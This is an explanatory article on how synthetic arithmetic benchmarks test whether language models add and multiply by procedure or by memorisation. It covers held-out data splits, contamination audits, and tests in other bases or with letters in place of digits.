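# Testing Algorithmic Reasoning in Language Models with Synthetic Arithmetic: Benchmark Design and Validity

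## What is a synthetic arithmetic benchmark, and why use one?

A synthetic arithmetic benchmark is a set of calculation problems, with correct answers, that a computer program generates to test a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. In most of the problems, the model has to add or multiply two whole numbers. Researchers use these benchmarks to find out whether a model has learned the procedure for adding or multiplying, or relies on remembered examples and rules of thumb.

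A typical item reads:

> What is 48203917556082914637 + 31957640288415390826? Write just the answer.

In a synthetic arithmetic benchmark, the program that picks the two numbers also computes their sum. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 random pairs at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Its grader removed any commas from a reply, took the run of digits closest to the true sum, and accepted it only if every digit matched. If the sum was 80161557844498305463, a reply with 19 of the 20 digits correct would score zero. At 20 digits, most of the models already made a noticeable share of errors. The models tested, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier and have since been succeeded by newer ones, so the error rates describe only that generation.

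Addition is useful for testing language models because there are so many possible problems. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and no body of training text could hold more than a negligible fraction of them. A model that consistently adds such numbers correctly must be doing something other than looking answers up, but researchers disagree about what. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews findings that point in opposite directions: a tiny two-layer network can learn to add columns and manage carries, while large models that add ordinary numbers well do poorly when the problem uses unfamiliar symbols.

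### How a model reads and writes a number

Before text reaches a model, software splits it into tokens from a fixed list. A token can be a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. According to Bie and colleagues, GPT-5's software splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so the first number above begins 482, 039, 175, whereas a person would begin with 48, 203, 917. The model writes its reply one token at a time, from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one and adds it to the text.

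Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a long list of numbers and revise those lists in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from other tokens. Attention by itself doesn't register the order of tokens, so designers add a position encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. Arithmetic depends heavily on this encoding. If a model reads digit by digit, the five 8s in the two numbers above are identical tokens, and only their positions show which digit each one lines up with.

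Researchers train a model on one set of items and test it on another. The test is in-distribution if its items are drawn in the same way as the training items, and out-of-distribution if they are drawn differently, for example by using longer numbers. Length generalisation means answering correctly on inputs longer than any in training. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tests this by training models on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and testing them on lengths from 20 to 60 digits in steps of five. An answer counts only if the whole output is right, including the token that marks its end, which researchers call exact match. The extrapolation ratio summarises the result of such a test as the longest length solved to a stated accuracy, divided by the longest training length. In this set-up, a model that met the stated accuracy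 up to 60 digits would have a ratio of a little over 3.

Without the instruction to write just the answer, many models first write out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, which gives them extra computation and a place to keep partial results.

### Column addition and long multiplication

The procedure that an addition test looks for is the one children learn at school. It starts at the right, with the units. Here it is for 147 + 255, an example that Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, use:

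| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Let tᵢ be the sum of the digits in column i and cᵢ the carry coming into it, with c₀ = 0. The column's total is Tᵢ = tᵢ + cᵢ. The digit to write is Tᵢ mod 10 (the remainder after division by 10), and the carry into the next column is ⌊Tᵢ / 10⌋ (the quotient, rounded down). These rules are the same for any number of columns, so a model that has learned them should be able to add longer numbers than it trained on.

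In this sum, a carry starts in the units column and passes through the tens into the hundreds. Such a run of columns is called a carry chain. It is awkward for a model that writes from left to right, because the model has to work out the whole chain before it writes the first digit. Here, the answer begins with 4 rather than 3 only because 7 + 5 in the units column exceeds 9.

Long multiplication takes more work than addition. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) calculate 12 × 34 by writing out two partial products, 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, and adding them to get 408. The first partial product uses the digit products 2 × 4 and 1 × 4, and the second uses 2 × 3 and 1 × 3. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from zero at the right, the total for column k is the sum of every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k,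 plus the carry from the column before. In the example, the tens column adds up to 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so its digit is 0 and 1 is carried. Every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so two d-digit numbers need d² digit products. Adding two 20-digit numbers takes 20 column sums, while multiplying them takes 400 digit products plus the additions needed to combine them.

In an early test by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), reported in *Faith and Fate*, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right but only 4% of four-digit by four-digit products. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attribute this drop to the quadratic growth in interactions between digits, but that growth cannot be the whole explanation. Going from three digits to four raises the number of digit products from 9 to 16, and if each product failed independently at a constant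 rate, accuracy would fall only to about 39%. Larger column sums, longer carry chains or a scarcity of four-digit examples in the training text may account for the rest of the drop.

### Memorisation, heuristics and algorithms

Memorisation means recalling a stored problem with its answer, or a close variant of one. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a small transformer on three quarters of the 16,384 possible sums of two seven-digit binary numbers. In fewer than 50 passes through the data, it learned to solve the remaining quarter almost perfectly. They then replaced the answers with random ones, which left no rule to learn and made memorisation the only option. The same network needed 1,000 passes to reproduce 87.8% of its training answers and made no progress on the held-out items. Learning to add was evidently easier for this network than memorising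 answers.

A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer on many inputs but not on all. Baeumel and colleagues found that two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, behave as though they worked out each carry from the one column to the right and ignored everything beyond it. For 147 + 293 this is enough, because 4 + 9 = 13 and a carry is certain. For 147 + 255 the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and the rule is right only half the time in such cases. They put its accuracy on the leading digit at 97.4%, because it fails half the time for one of the 19 possible column sums. But the sums are not equally common. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs add up to 9, so on random digits the rule should be right 95% of the time. The two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%, which fits either figure about equally well. A model that uses this rule can look competent on a three-digit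 test, but on 20-digit numbers the rule would get the whole sum right only about 36% of the time.

An algorithm, such as the column procedure, gives the right answer for every input of its kind, but the lines between algorithms, memorisation and shortcuts are not sharp. Even column addition relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of Llama 3 8B and three other open models as they solved problems with small numbers (up to 1,000 in Llama's case). They found a large set of crude rules whose effects add up. For instance, one component favours answers between 150 and 180 whenever the result of a subtraction falls in that range, which narrows down the answer to 226 − 68 but doesn't determine it. Dziri and colleagues argue that models match fragments of calculations from their training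 data and string them together, which is more than recalling whole answers but less than a general procedure. Some shortcuts always work. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can always get it right while ignoring the other digits.

No finite test can separate these possibilities completely. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined an operation, "quus", that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit "plus" and "quus" equally well. The same problem arises with real training data. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes artificial controllers for binary addition and multiplication that reproduce the expert traces used in training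 but are spurious. Passing a test still rules out specific alternatives. Reliable sums at 20 digits rule out the one-column carry rule, and reliable sums at 60 digits rule out any method that fails at 40.

### Training a small model and testing a finished one

Two quite different kinds of study use these items, and summaries of the field often run them together.

In a from-scratch study, researchers train a small model themselves and know every example that went into it. The multiplication experiments in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) draw on the million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000, with training sets of 500 to 500,000 examples and separate items for validation. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) trains tiny models on two-digit sums such as 49+07=056, then adds three-digit sums to the test, sorted by where the carries fall. Researchers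 can also change one part of the setup, train again and compare the results. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) found in this way that reversing the digits of the answer improves accuracy. Bai and colleagues trained the same two-layer network on four-digit multiplication in two ways. Its accuracy stayed below 1% with ordinary training, but reached 100% when the training data at first included the intermediate steps and then gradually dropped them. The network therefore had the capacity to solve the task, but ordinary training failed to find the solution. From-scratch studies can show what a given design can learn under given conditions, but not how GPT-5 does arithmetic.

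The study by Bie and colleagues belongs to the other kind, in which researchers only test a finished general-purpose model. Outsiders mostly do not know what such a model was trained on. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) reports that the researchers could not tell which items were in-distribution for ChatGPT. It uses easy and hard questions as stand-ins for in-distribution and out-of-distribution items, on the reasoning that big numbers and long expressions rarely occur in training text. This is only a guess, though a sensible one. Testing a finished model shows how reliable it is on certain items with a certain prompt, and what its errors look like. It cannot establish length generalisation, because nobody outside the company that trained the model knows the longest sum in the training data. A failure also does not show that transformers are unable to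 learn addition.

Some studies fall in between because they train an existing model further on arithmetic. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) found that models pretrained on general text needed about a tenth as many examples to master 60-digit addition as models without pretraining. Pretraining evidently contributes something, but the researchers cannot tell what from their records of the arithmetic data.

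### Why arithmetic

A program can compute the right answer to any arithmetic item, so nobody has to write or check an answer key. The supply of new items is also practically unlimited. For example, the arithmetic tasks in *BeyondBench* (2025) use lists of 8 to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, which allows more than 10¹⁵ different problems per task.

Synthetic benchmarks also let researchers adjust difficulty. Patil and colleagues point out that a fixed set of questions loses its value once models solve nearly all of it, whereas they can generate a harder set by changing one integer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses tasks that are easy but tedious for people and increases their difficulty until leading models fail.

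Researchers also know every intermediate value, so they can compare each carry and partial product with the model's written working, or search for those values inside the network. Blending the answers to similar examples, a strategy that works well on other tasks, works poorly for addition because similar questions can have very different answers. Maltoni and Ferrara give the example of 1 + 126 and 1 + 127. In binary, the questions differ in one digit, but the answers, 01111111 and 10000000, differ in all eight.

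Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure, which here means how well a score on such a narrow task reflects general reasoning.

### The early benchmarks

Much of the current design of these benchmarks goes back to *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used a program to generate questions on the mathematics that British pupils learn up to the age of 16. This gave them control over difficulty, but without the varied language of human-written questions. Each question type had two million training examples. The interpolation test set used the same types of question, with at most 2% of the items repeated from training. The extrapolation set used larger numbers, more numbers or more steps than the training questions. An answer counted as correct only if it matched character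 for character. A transformer averaged 76% on interpolation and 50% on extrapolation.

The transformer's accuracy varied widely by question type. It scored 90% or more when adding and subtracting several numbers, and when multiplying and dividing them. It scored only about 50% when a question mixed all four operations with brackets, which required it to work out intermediate values. When asked to add up a row of ones, it was correct for up to six ones but answered 6 when there were seven. Saxton and colleagues concluded that the models were learning "relatively shallow tricks".

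Nogueira and colleagues tested only addition and subtraction, but with much longer numbers. Their largest model got 98.8% of 60-digit sums right after training on numbers of up to 50 digits, but none of the 20-digit sums after training on up to 15 digits. The ratio of test length to maximum training length was similar in both tests (1.2 and 1.33), so a report of "extrapolation" means little without the lengths. The way the digits were written also made a large difference to accuracy.

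In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested two still simpler operations, copying and reversing, alongside addition. After training on numbers of up to five digits, the model T5 copied random seven-digit numbers almost without error, but it scored only 78% on five-digit numbers that repeat a single digit, such as 22222. Copying involves no calculation, so the difficulty there is keeping track of position. Their remedy, which they called a tutor, had the model output cursor movements and calls to a ready-made function that adds single digits. With it, the model scored 100% at every length they tried. Because the function did the adding, this result is stronger evidence that the model could follow a routine than that it could add.

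Specialised designs have since extrapolated to much longer numbers. *Differentiable Exact Learning* reports training models on addition with numbers of at most 3 digits and multiplication with at most 5. Several runs then handled 5,000-digit sums and 1,000-digit products, the longest in the test, for extrapolation ratios of about 1,700 and 200. Success varied with the training schedule, and one variant of the design could not fit even small sets of decimal training examples.

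## How can test items be chosen so that memorised answers do not help?

Recall alone could explain a perfect score on three-digit sums, but not a good score on random ten-digit sums. The 900 three-digit numbers form 810,000 ordered pairs, and a table of all their sums would take up about ten megabytes as text, which a large model could memorise. Ten-digit numbers form about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs. A table of their sums would be more than three billion times as long as the Pile, the 800-gigabyte collection of English text that Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) examined in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*.

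However, a model can easily memorise the pieces of a ten-digit sum. There are only 200 possible columns, since each of the 100 digit pairs can occur with or without an incoming carry. A model that reads three digits at a time could memorise two million sums of three-digit blocks and then add ten-digit numbers in four look-ups. Memorising such pieces does not rule out algorithmic reasoning, because column addition needs them too. Counting the possible sums does not show how the model combines the pieces or whether its method works on every input.

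### Holding out pairs, numbers and digits

Researchers who train a model themselves can keep chosen items out of its training data, most simply by holding out random pairs of numbers. This prevents exact recall, but most held-out pairs still have close neighbours in the training data. Maltoni and Ferrara trained on three quarters of all pairs, so for a held-out problem such as 50 + 60, there was about a 99.6% chance that the training data included at least one of 49 + 60, 51 + 60, 50 + 59 and 50 + 61.

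*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* describes a way to fill gaps in an addition table without using digits or carries. If the table has the sum i + j in row i and column j, any missing entry can be worked out from three others. For example, 23 + 45 = (23 + 10) + (50 + 45) − (50 + 10) = 33 + 95 − 60 = 68. The table is a matrix of rank 2, and standard algorithms can complete such matrices from a small sample of entries. One of these algorithms needed about 1,500 of the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100, and a small transformer began to add almost perfectly at about the same number of examples. Success on randomly held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned column addition.

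Matrix completion fails when a whole row and column are missing, so the researchers next removed entire numbers from the training data. Even with 500 of the numbers below 1,000 removed, a network that wrote the digits of its answers in reverse order scored 100% on the missing numbers. It must have been using their digits, since it had never seen the numbers themselves.

They then trained the same kind of network without any 5s in the units place. It got only 66% of sums with a 5 there right, compared with 99.9% when nothing was missing. About 19% of random pairs have a 5 in the units place of at least one number, so these items account for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, to 93.3%. Column addition treats a 5 the same way in every column. The network had seen plenty of 5s in the tens and hundreds, but only partly applied what it learned there to the units. Holding out digit patterns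 thus revealed a weakness that had not appeared when they held out whole numbers.

Maltoni and Ferrara tested another kind of gap by holding out a solid block of pairs in which both numbers lie between 32 and 95. Accuracy on the block was 93.7% for addition, down from 100% with a random split, and 94.3% for multiplication, down 4.6 percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed when they instead held out the same number of pairs that are similar only as strings of binary digits. They infer that the network converts digits into something like magnitudes and estimates the result from those. The results fit this account, but the block is a fairly mild test because training data surrounds it and every number in it also appears in training, paired with numbers outside the block.

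The order of the numbers also matters, because 23 + 45 is hardly new to a model trained on 45 + 23. Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, tested this on sums with several terms. They also invented an operation that assigns a random symbol to each collection of inputs, whatever their order. Because the symbols are random, a model can answer an unseen order only by recalling the answer to an order it has seen, and they found that models could do this. In a random split like Maltoni and Ferrara's, about three quarters of the held-out pairs also appear in the training data in reverse order. Putting both orders on the same side of the split prevents this overlap.

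### What happens as the training set grows

If a network starts by memorising, its accuracy on training items should rise well before its accuracy on held-out items. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* compares the two for ten-digit addition and three-digit multiplication. For each training set size, the researchers counted how many updates, up to a limit of 50,000, a small transformer needed to reach a given accuracy on training items and on held-out items.

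For addition, the two counts were similar. Even the largest training set, with 500,000 examples, contained only about one in 200 trillion possible pairs, so recalling whole answers can't explain the held-out scores. For multiplication, the network reached the lower accuracy levels much earlier on training items than on held-out ones, which is consistent with memorising some products first, but the gap narrowed at higher levels. Adding examples sped up generalisation at first and then made little difference. In a version with four-digit numbers and written-out partial products, however, larger training sets slowed it down.

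These sweeps measure how fast a network learns, not how reliable it becomes. The top accuracy level, nominally 98%, meant 79 correct answers out of 80. A network that is right 95% of the time would reach that score on about one in twelve sets of 80. The researchers recorded the first time a network reached it, whether or not the accuracy lasted.

The paper also measures memorisation more directly, using a different task in which the network fills in a table of scores comparing two strings of letters. The researchers added four random binary digits to each answer. No rule predicts these digits, so the network can only memorise them. With small training sets, it learned the tables and the random digits at a similar pace and failed on new tables. With larger sets, it learned the tables first, even though each has 36 entries. This method only roughly separates learning a rule from memorising,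 but it would be easy to add random digits to the answers to sums in the same way.

### Searching the training data

After training a model, its makers can no longer hold out test items, but they can search the training data for them. OpenAI did this for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports a search for 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions, written either with symbols or with words such as "plus". It found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions, so exact copies in those forms could explain very few correct answers. The search would have missed the same sum in the opposite order, in a table or in a differently worded sentence.

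Word problems need a looser search, because the same problem can be worded in many ways. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) searched its model's training text for 100 problems from the MATH benchmark. These were problems that a version of the model with 62 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had answered correctly and most consistently. The researchers scored passages of the training text for similarity to these problems and read the 250 closest documents, but found none of the problems there.

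One can also test for memorisation by slightly changing a familiar item. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 to 12345678 + 87654321, a sum that probably appears on many web pages. When the researchers dropped the last digit of the second number, GPT-3 gave the same answer instead of 21111110. They guess that it remembered the first sum. A single case can't show how common this is, and GPT-3 may have misread the length of the number, but the check is easy to repeat on many items.

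Razeghi and colleagues argue that searching for whole problems is not enough, because accuracy also depends on how often the individual numbers occur in the training text. They counted numbers in the Pile and tested GPT-J, an open model trained on it. The problems combined a first number below 100 with a second number from 1 to 50. They then compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the first numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth:

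| Task, with two solved examples in the prompt | Overall accuracy | Gap between most and least frequent tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points |

For multiplication, the gap grew to 89.9 points when they counted how often the first number and the answer appeared within five words of each other.

These gaps are very large, but frequent numbers also differ from rare ones in other ways. Small and round numbers are common in text, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87 whatever the method. Size can hardly explain why GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, though 24 has other properties that might help. Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim. They also found no gap when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. After seeing eight examples, it was right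 99.6% of the time for both common and rare numbers. But when almost every answer is correct, there can't be much of a gap, whatever method the model uses.

### Do models piece together remembered fragments?

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues looked at the frequency of whole steps in a calculation instead of single numbers. They tested the early 2023 versions of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. The scores are now outdated, but people still cite the study as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

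The study represents each calculation as a computation graph, a diagram in which each point holds a value and arrows lead to it from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the final digit is 3 and the carry is 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, and adding the carry makes 34. Writing the 3 after 34 gives 343. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest path, which shows how many steps must be done in sequence.

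For each value in the graph, Dziri and colleagues take the subgraph made up of that value and everything it depends on. They count it as seen in training if an identical subgraph appears in the graph of a training problem. The carry of 6 depends only on 7 and 9, so its subgraph counts as seen if the training data includes 7 × 29. The 34 depends on all three digits, so the data would have to include a problem such as 7 × 149.

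GPT-3 was trained further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, up to three digits by three digits and four digits by two digits. It was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training on written-out working led to the same pattern. Training for much longer, which cost $50,000 for one run, did not help either. To test whether the splitting of numbers into tokens was to blame, GPT2-XL was trained from scratch on 90 million problems with one token per digit. It still failed on three-digit by three-digit problems.

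Dziri and colleagues found that the subgraphs behind right answers had occurred significantly more often in training than those behind wrong answers. They also found many correct answers that did not follow from the working. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size the model had not trained on, 82.3% of correct answers came after working with at least one error. They take these findings as evidence that the models match stored fragments.

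The correlation with training frequency is poor evidence for this conclusion, because an imperfectly learned algorithm would produce it too. A model that does carry out long multiplication may have learned some digit products more reliably than others. It will probably be best at the products that appeared most often in training, so it will solve more of the problems that contain them.

Another problem is that the study's formal definition takes the subgraphs from the model's own working, not from the correct working. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 62, neither that step nor any later step that depends on it can occur in error-free training data. Wrong answers would then appear to come from unfamiliar steps even if the model's errors were random.

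The drop in accuracy on larger problems is stronger evidence. Dziri and colleagues prove that if each step fails independently with probability ε, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially. Accuracy would therefore fall even if a model carried out a correct algorithm carelessly. At 99% accuracy per step, it would get 16 single-digit products all right about 85% of the time, but 400 only about 2% of the time. However, a constant error rate cannot explain why a model is nearly perfect at the sizes it trained on and fails completely just beyond them. GPT-3 evidently had not learned a procedure that works at every size. The drop alone does not show whether it was matching fragments or had learned a procedure but lost track of which digits belonged together in longer numbers.

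A decisive experiment would make certain steps rare in training and leave everything else the same. The test with the missing 5s comes close, because the researchers controlled which digits the network saw in which column. Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity, but Dziri and colleagues had no access to this in the models they tested. They acknowledge that they could establish only a correlation between a model's output and the working before it.

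### Fresh problems and contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. One remedy is to generate new items after the model has finished training. Most generators start from a seed, a number that determines all their random choices. Researchers can reuse a seed to reproduce a test or change it to get a new one. A new seed helps only if the range of possible problems is large, because items drawn from a small range may already be in the training data. For example, there are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers to add.

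In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used newly generated arithmetic problems to investigate a result in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and is adjusted to make rewarded attempts, normally those with correct answers, more likely. Earlier studies had found that Qwen2.5, a family of open models from China, improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama, a comparable family from Meta, gained little or nothing. Either Qwen was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped, or its earlier training data had included the benchmark problems.

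To test for memorisation, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Qwen completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, despite seeing only part of each question. The figures for Llama were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark from May 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly. Its training data very likely included MATH-500.

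They then built RandomCalculation, a generator of expressions with 1 to 20 steps. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using the four basic operations. They trained Qwen on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems. With correct rewards, its scores rose steadily and exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination, because random rewards had led Qwen to retrieve answers it had memorised. Part of the apparent gain arose because the untrained Qwen did worse when questions came in the standard chat format, and training helped it adapt to that format.

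The audit convincingly shows that Qwen had seen MATH-500. That this caused the gains is likely but less certain, because the new test differed from the old one in more than freshness. It replaced word problems with bare calculations, and it used a different reward. Many answers in RandomCalculation are long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit:

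r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This reward can be high even when a model skips most of the calculation. One of their sample problems is 45² plus 81² minus a complicated fraction, and the answer is 8586.000365 to six decimal places. A model that ignored the fraction and answered 8586 would earn 0.9998. A fresh set of word problems like those in MATH-500, scored the same way as the original, would have been a closer comparison.

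Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made that kind of comparison for GSM8k, a popular set of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems meant to match GSM8k in style and difficulty. People solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was probably no harder. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probabilities to the text of the GSM8k questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. The leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, so contamination explained only part of its GSM8k score.

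Writing new problems by hand is expensive, and the set becomes less useful once it gets into training data. GSM-Symbolic instead turns GSM8K questions into templates, which a program fills with new names and numbers. Zhang and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this type cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. New numbers leave the solution steps unchanged, so a model that remembers how to solve the original question can reuse them.

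## Does the skill survive when the symbols or the rules are changed?

New numbers keep a model from recalling whole answers, but the problems still use the familiar ten digits, plus sign and base 10. Researchers can change these as well. Column addition works the same way whichever number comes first and whatever symbols stand for the digits. It also works in other bases, as long as the carry happens when a column's total reaches the base. Remembering that 27 + 15 makes 42 doesn't help once letters replace the digits, and it gives the wrong answer in base 9.

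| Version | Problem | Units column | Tens column | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10 | 27 + 15 | 7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 42 |
| Order swapped | 15 + 27 | 5 + 7 = 12, write 2, carry 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 42 |
| Base 9 | 27 + 15 | 7 + 5 = one nine and 3, write 3, carry 1 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 43 |
| Letters | ay + dv | y + v = da, write a, carry d | a + d + d = h | ha |

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the one to its right, so 27 means two nines plus seven, or 25 in base 10. The letters follow a code from the tests in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025), in which u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9.

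Some items cannot show whether a model has switched to the new base, because a model that ignores the base still gets them right. For example, 21 + 15 is 36 in both base 9 and base 10, since the digits in each column add up to less than 9. About 24% of random pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers have sums with the same digits in both bases.

### Addition in other bases

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. (This is a different team from the one that tested Qwen on random calculations.) To check that the models had understood the instruction, they also asked which number comes next after a given one in the stated base. GPT-4 did best:

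| Base | Sums, no request for working | Sums, step by step | Sums, step by step after 16 worked examples | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100.0% |

It is probably a coincidence that GPT-4's 23.4% in base 9 is close to what a model would score on random items by ignoring the base. An early version of Claude scored 99.8% in base 10 and only 0.2% in base 9, so few test items can have had the same answer in both bases.

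Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on habits specific to base 10. GPT-4 added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. The gap between base 10 and the other bases widened with longer numbers. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4 still solved 83.4% of sums in base 10 but no more than 24% in any other base.

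Worked examples, however, probably helped GPT-4 to use a procedure it already had, at least in part. With 16 examples, its accuracy in base 8 matched its accuracy in base 10, and its accuracy in base 9 more than doubled. Base 9 has 162 possible columns, counting those with and without an incoming carry, and 16 two-digit sums can show at most 32 of them, so GPT-4 cannot have copied most of what it needed from the examples. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the finding that the gains levelled off before the gap with base 10 closed in bases 9, 11 and 16.

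*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares bases 7 and 10, using 32 attempts per problem. The repeated attempts are relevant to how to score a model that succeeds only some of the time.

### Letters in place of digits

Yan and colleagues generated 100,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. The set includes all pairs of numbers below 100, pairs of equal length from 3 to 20 digits, and extra pairs of very large numbers. Each pair appears in both orders, and some of the problems replace digits with letters, using ten codes. The abstract mentions 12 leading models, but the full results cover 38, mostly from 2024 and early 2025.

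The prompt for the letter problems does not say that the letters stand for digits. It lists all 55 sums of two letters, explains column addition and works through two examples, so it supplies almost the whole procedure. Even so, accuracy was far lower than with digits:

| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
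| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |

These figures come from the third version of the paper, and earlier versions differ. The abstract gives 7.5% as the upper limit for letters, but the paper's tables contradict this. The 7.5% is the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the highest accuracy on digits.

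Yan and colleagues also tested whether models that solve A + B can solve B + A. They ran each problem ten times and counted a violation if a model got one order right but failed on the other in at least five runs. When set to always pick the most probable token, three small models had violations on 15% to 27% of 50,000 pairs. Yan and colleagues see this as direct evidence that the models do not understand addition.

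However, random errors would have much the same effect. If a model is right with probability *p* regardless of the order, it will solve A + B and fail on B + A in *p*(1 − *p*) of cases. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 83% of problems, so random errors would produce violations on about 14% of pairs, and the test found 15%. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was right on 43%, the expected rate is 25% and the observed rate was 27%. The violations therefore add little to the accuracy scores. It is also odd that requiring the violation in all ten runs cut Llama's total from 13,324 to 4,546, because ten runs at this setting should be almost identical.

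They also test the effect of length, arguing that a model with a single procedure should never become more accurate as the numbers get longer. Many models' accuracy fell at four to six digits but recovered at eight to ten. The detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B show no such recovery, though. Its accuracy drops from 99% at three digits to 79% at nine, and then barely changes up to 13 digits.

A model with erratic accuracy may be switching between procedures. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that Gemini Pro's accuracy on plain addition did not follow the smooth curve that fitted two other models. When the prompt made Gemini work through the digits by a set procedure, its accuracy fitted the curve too. The paper suggests that Gemini normally uses different procedures for numbers of different lengths.

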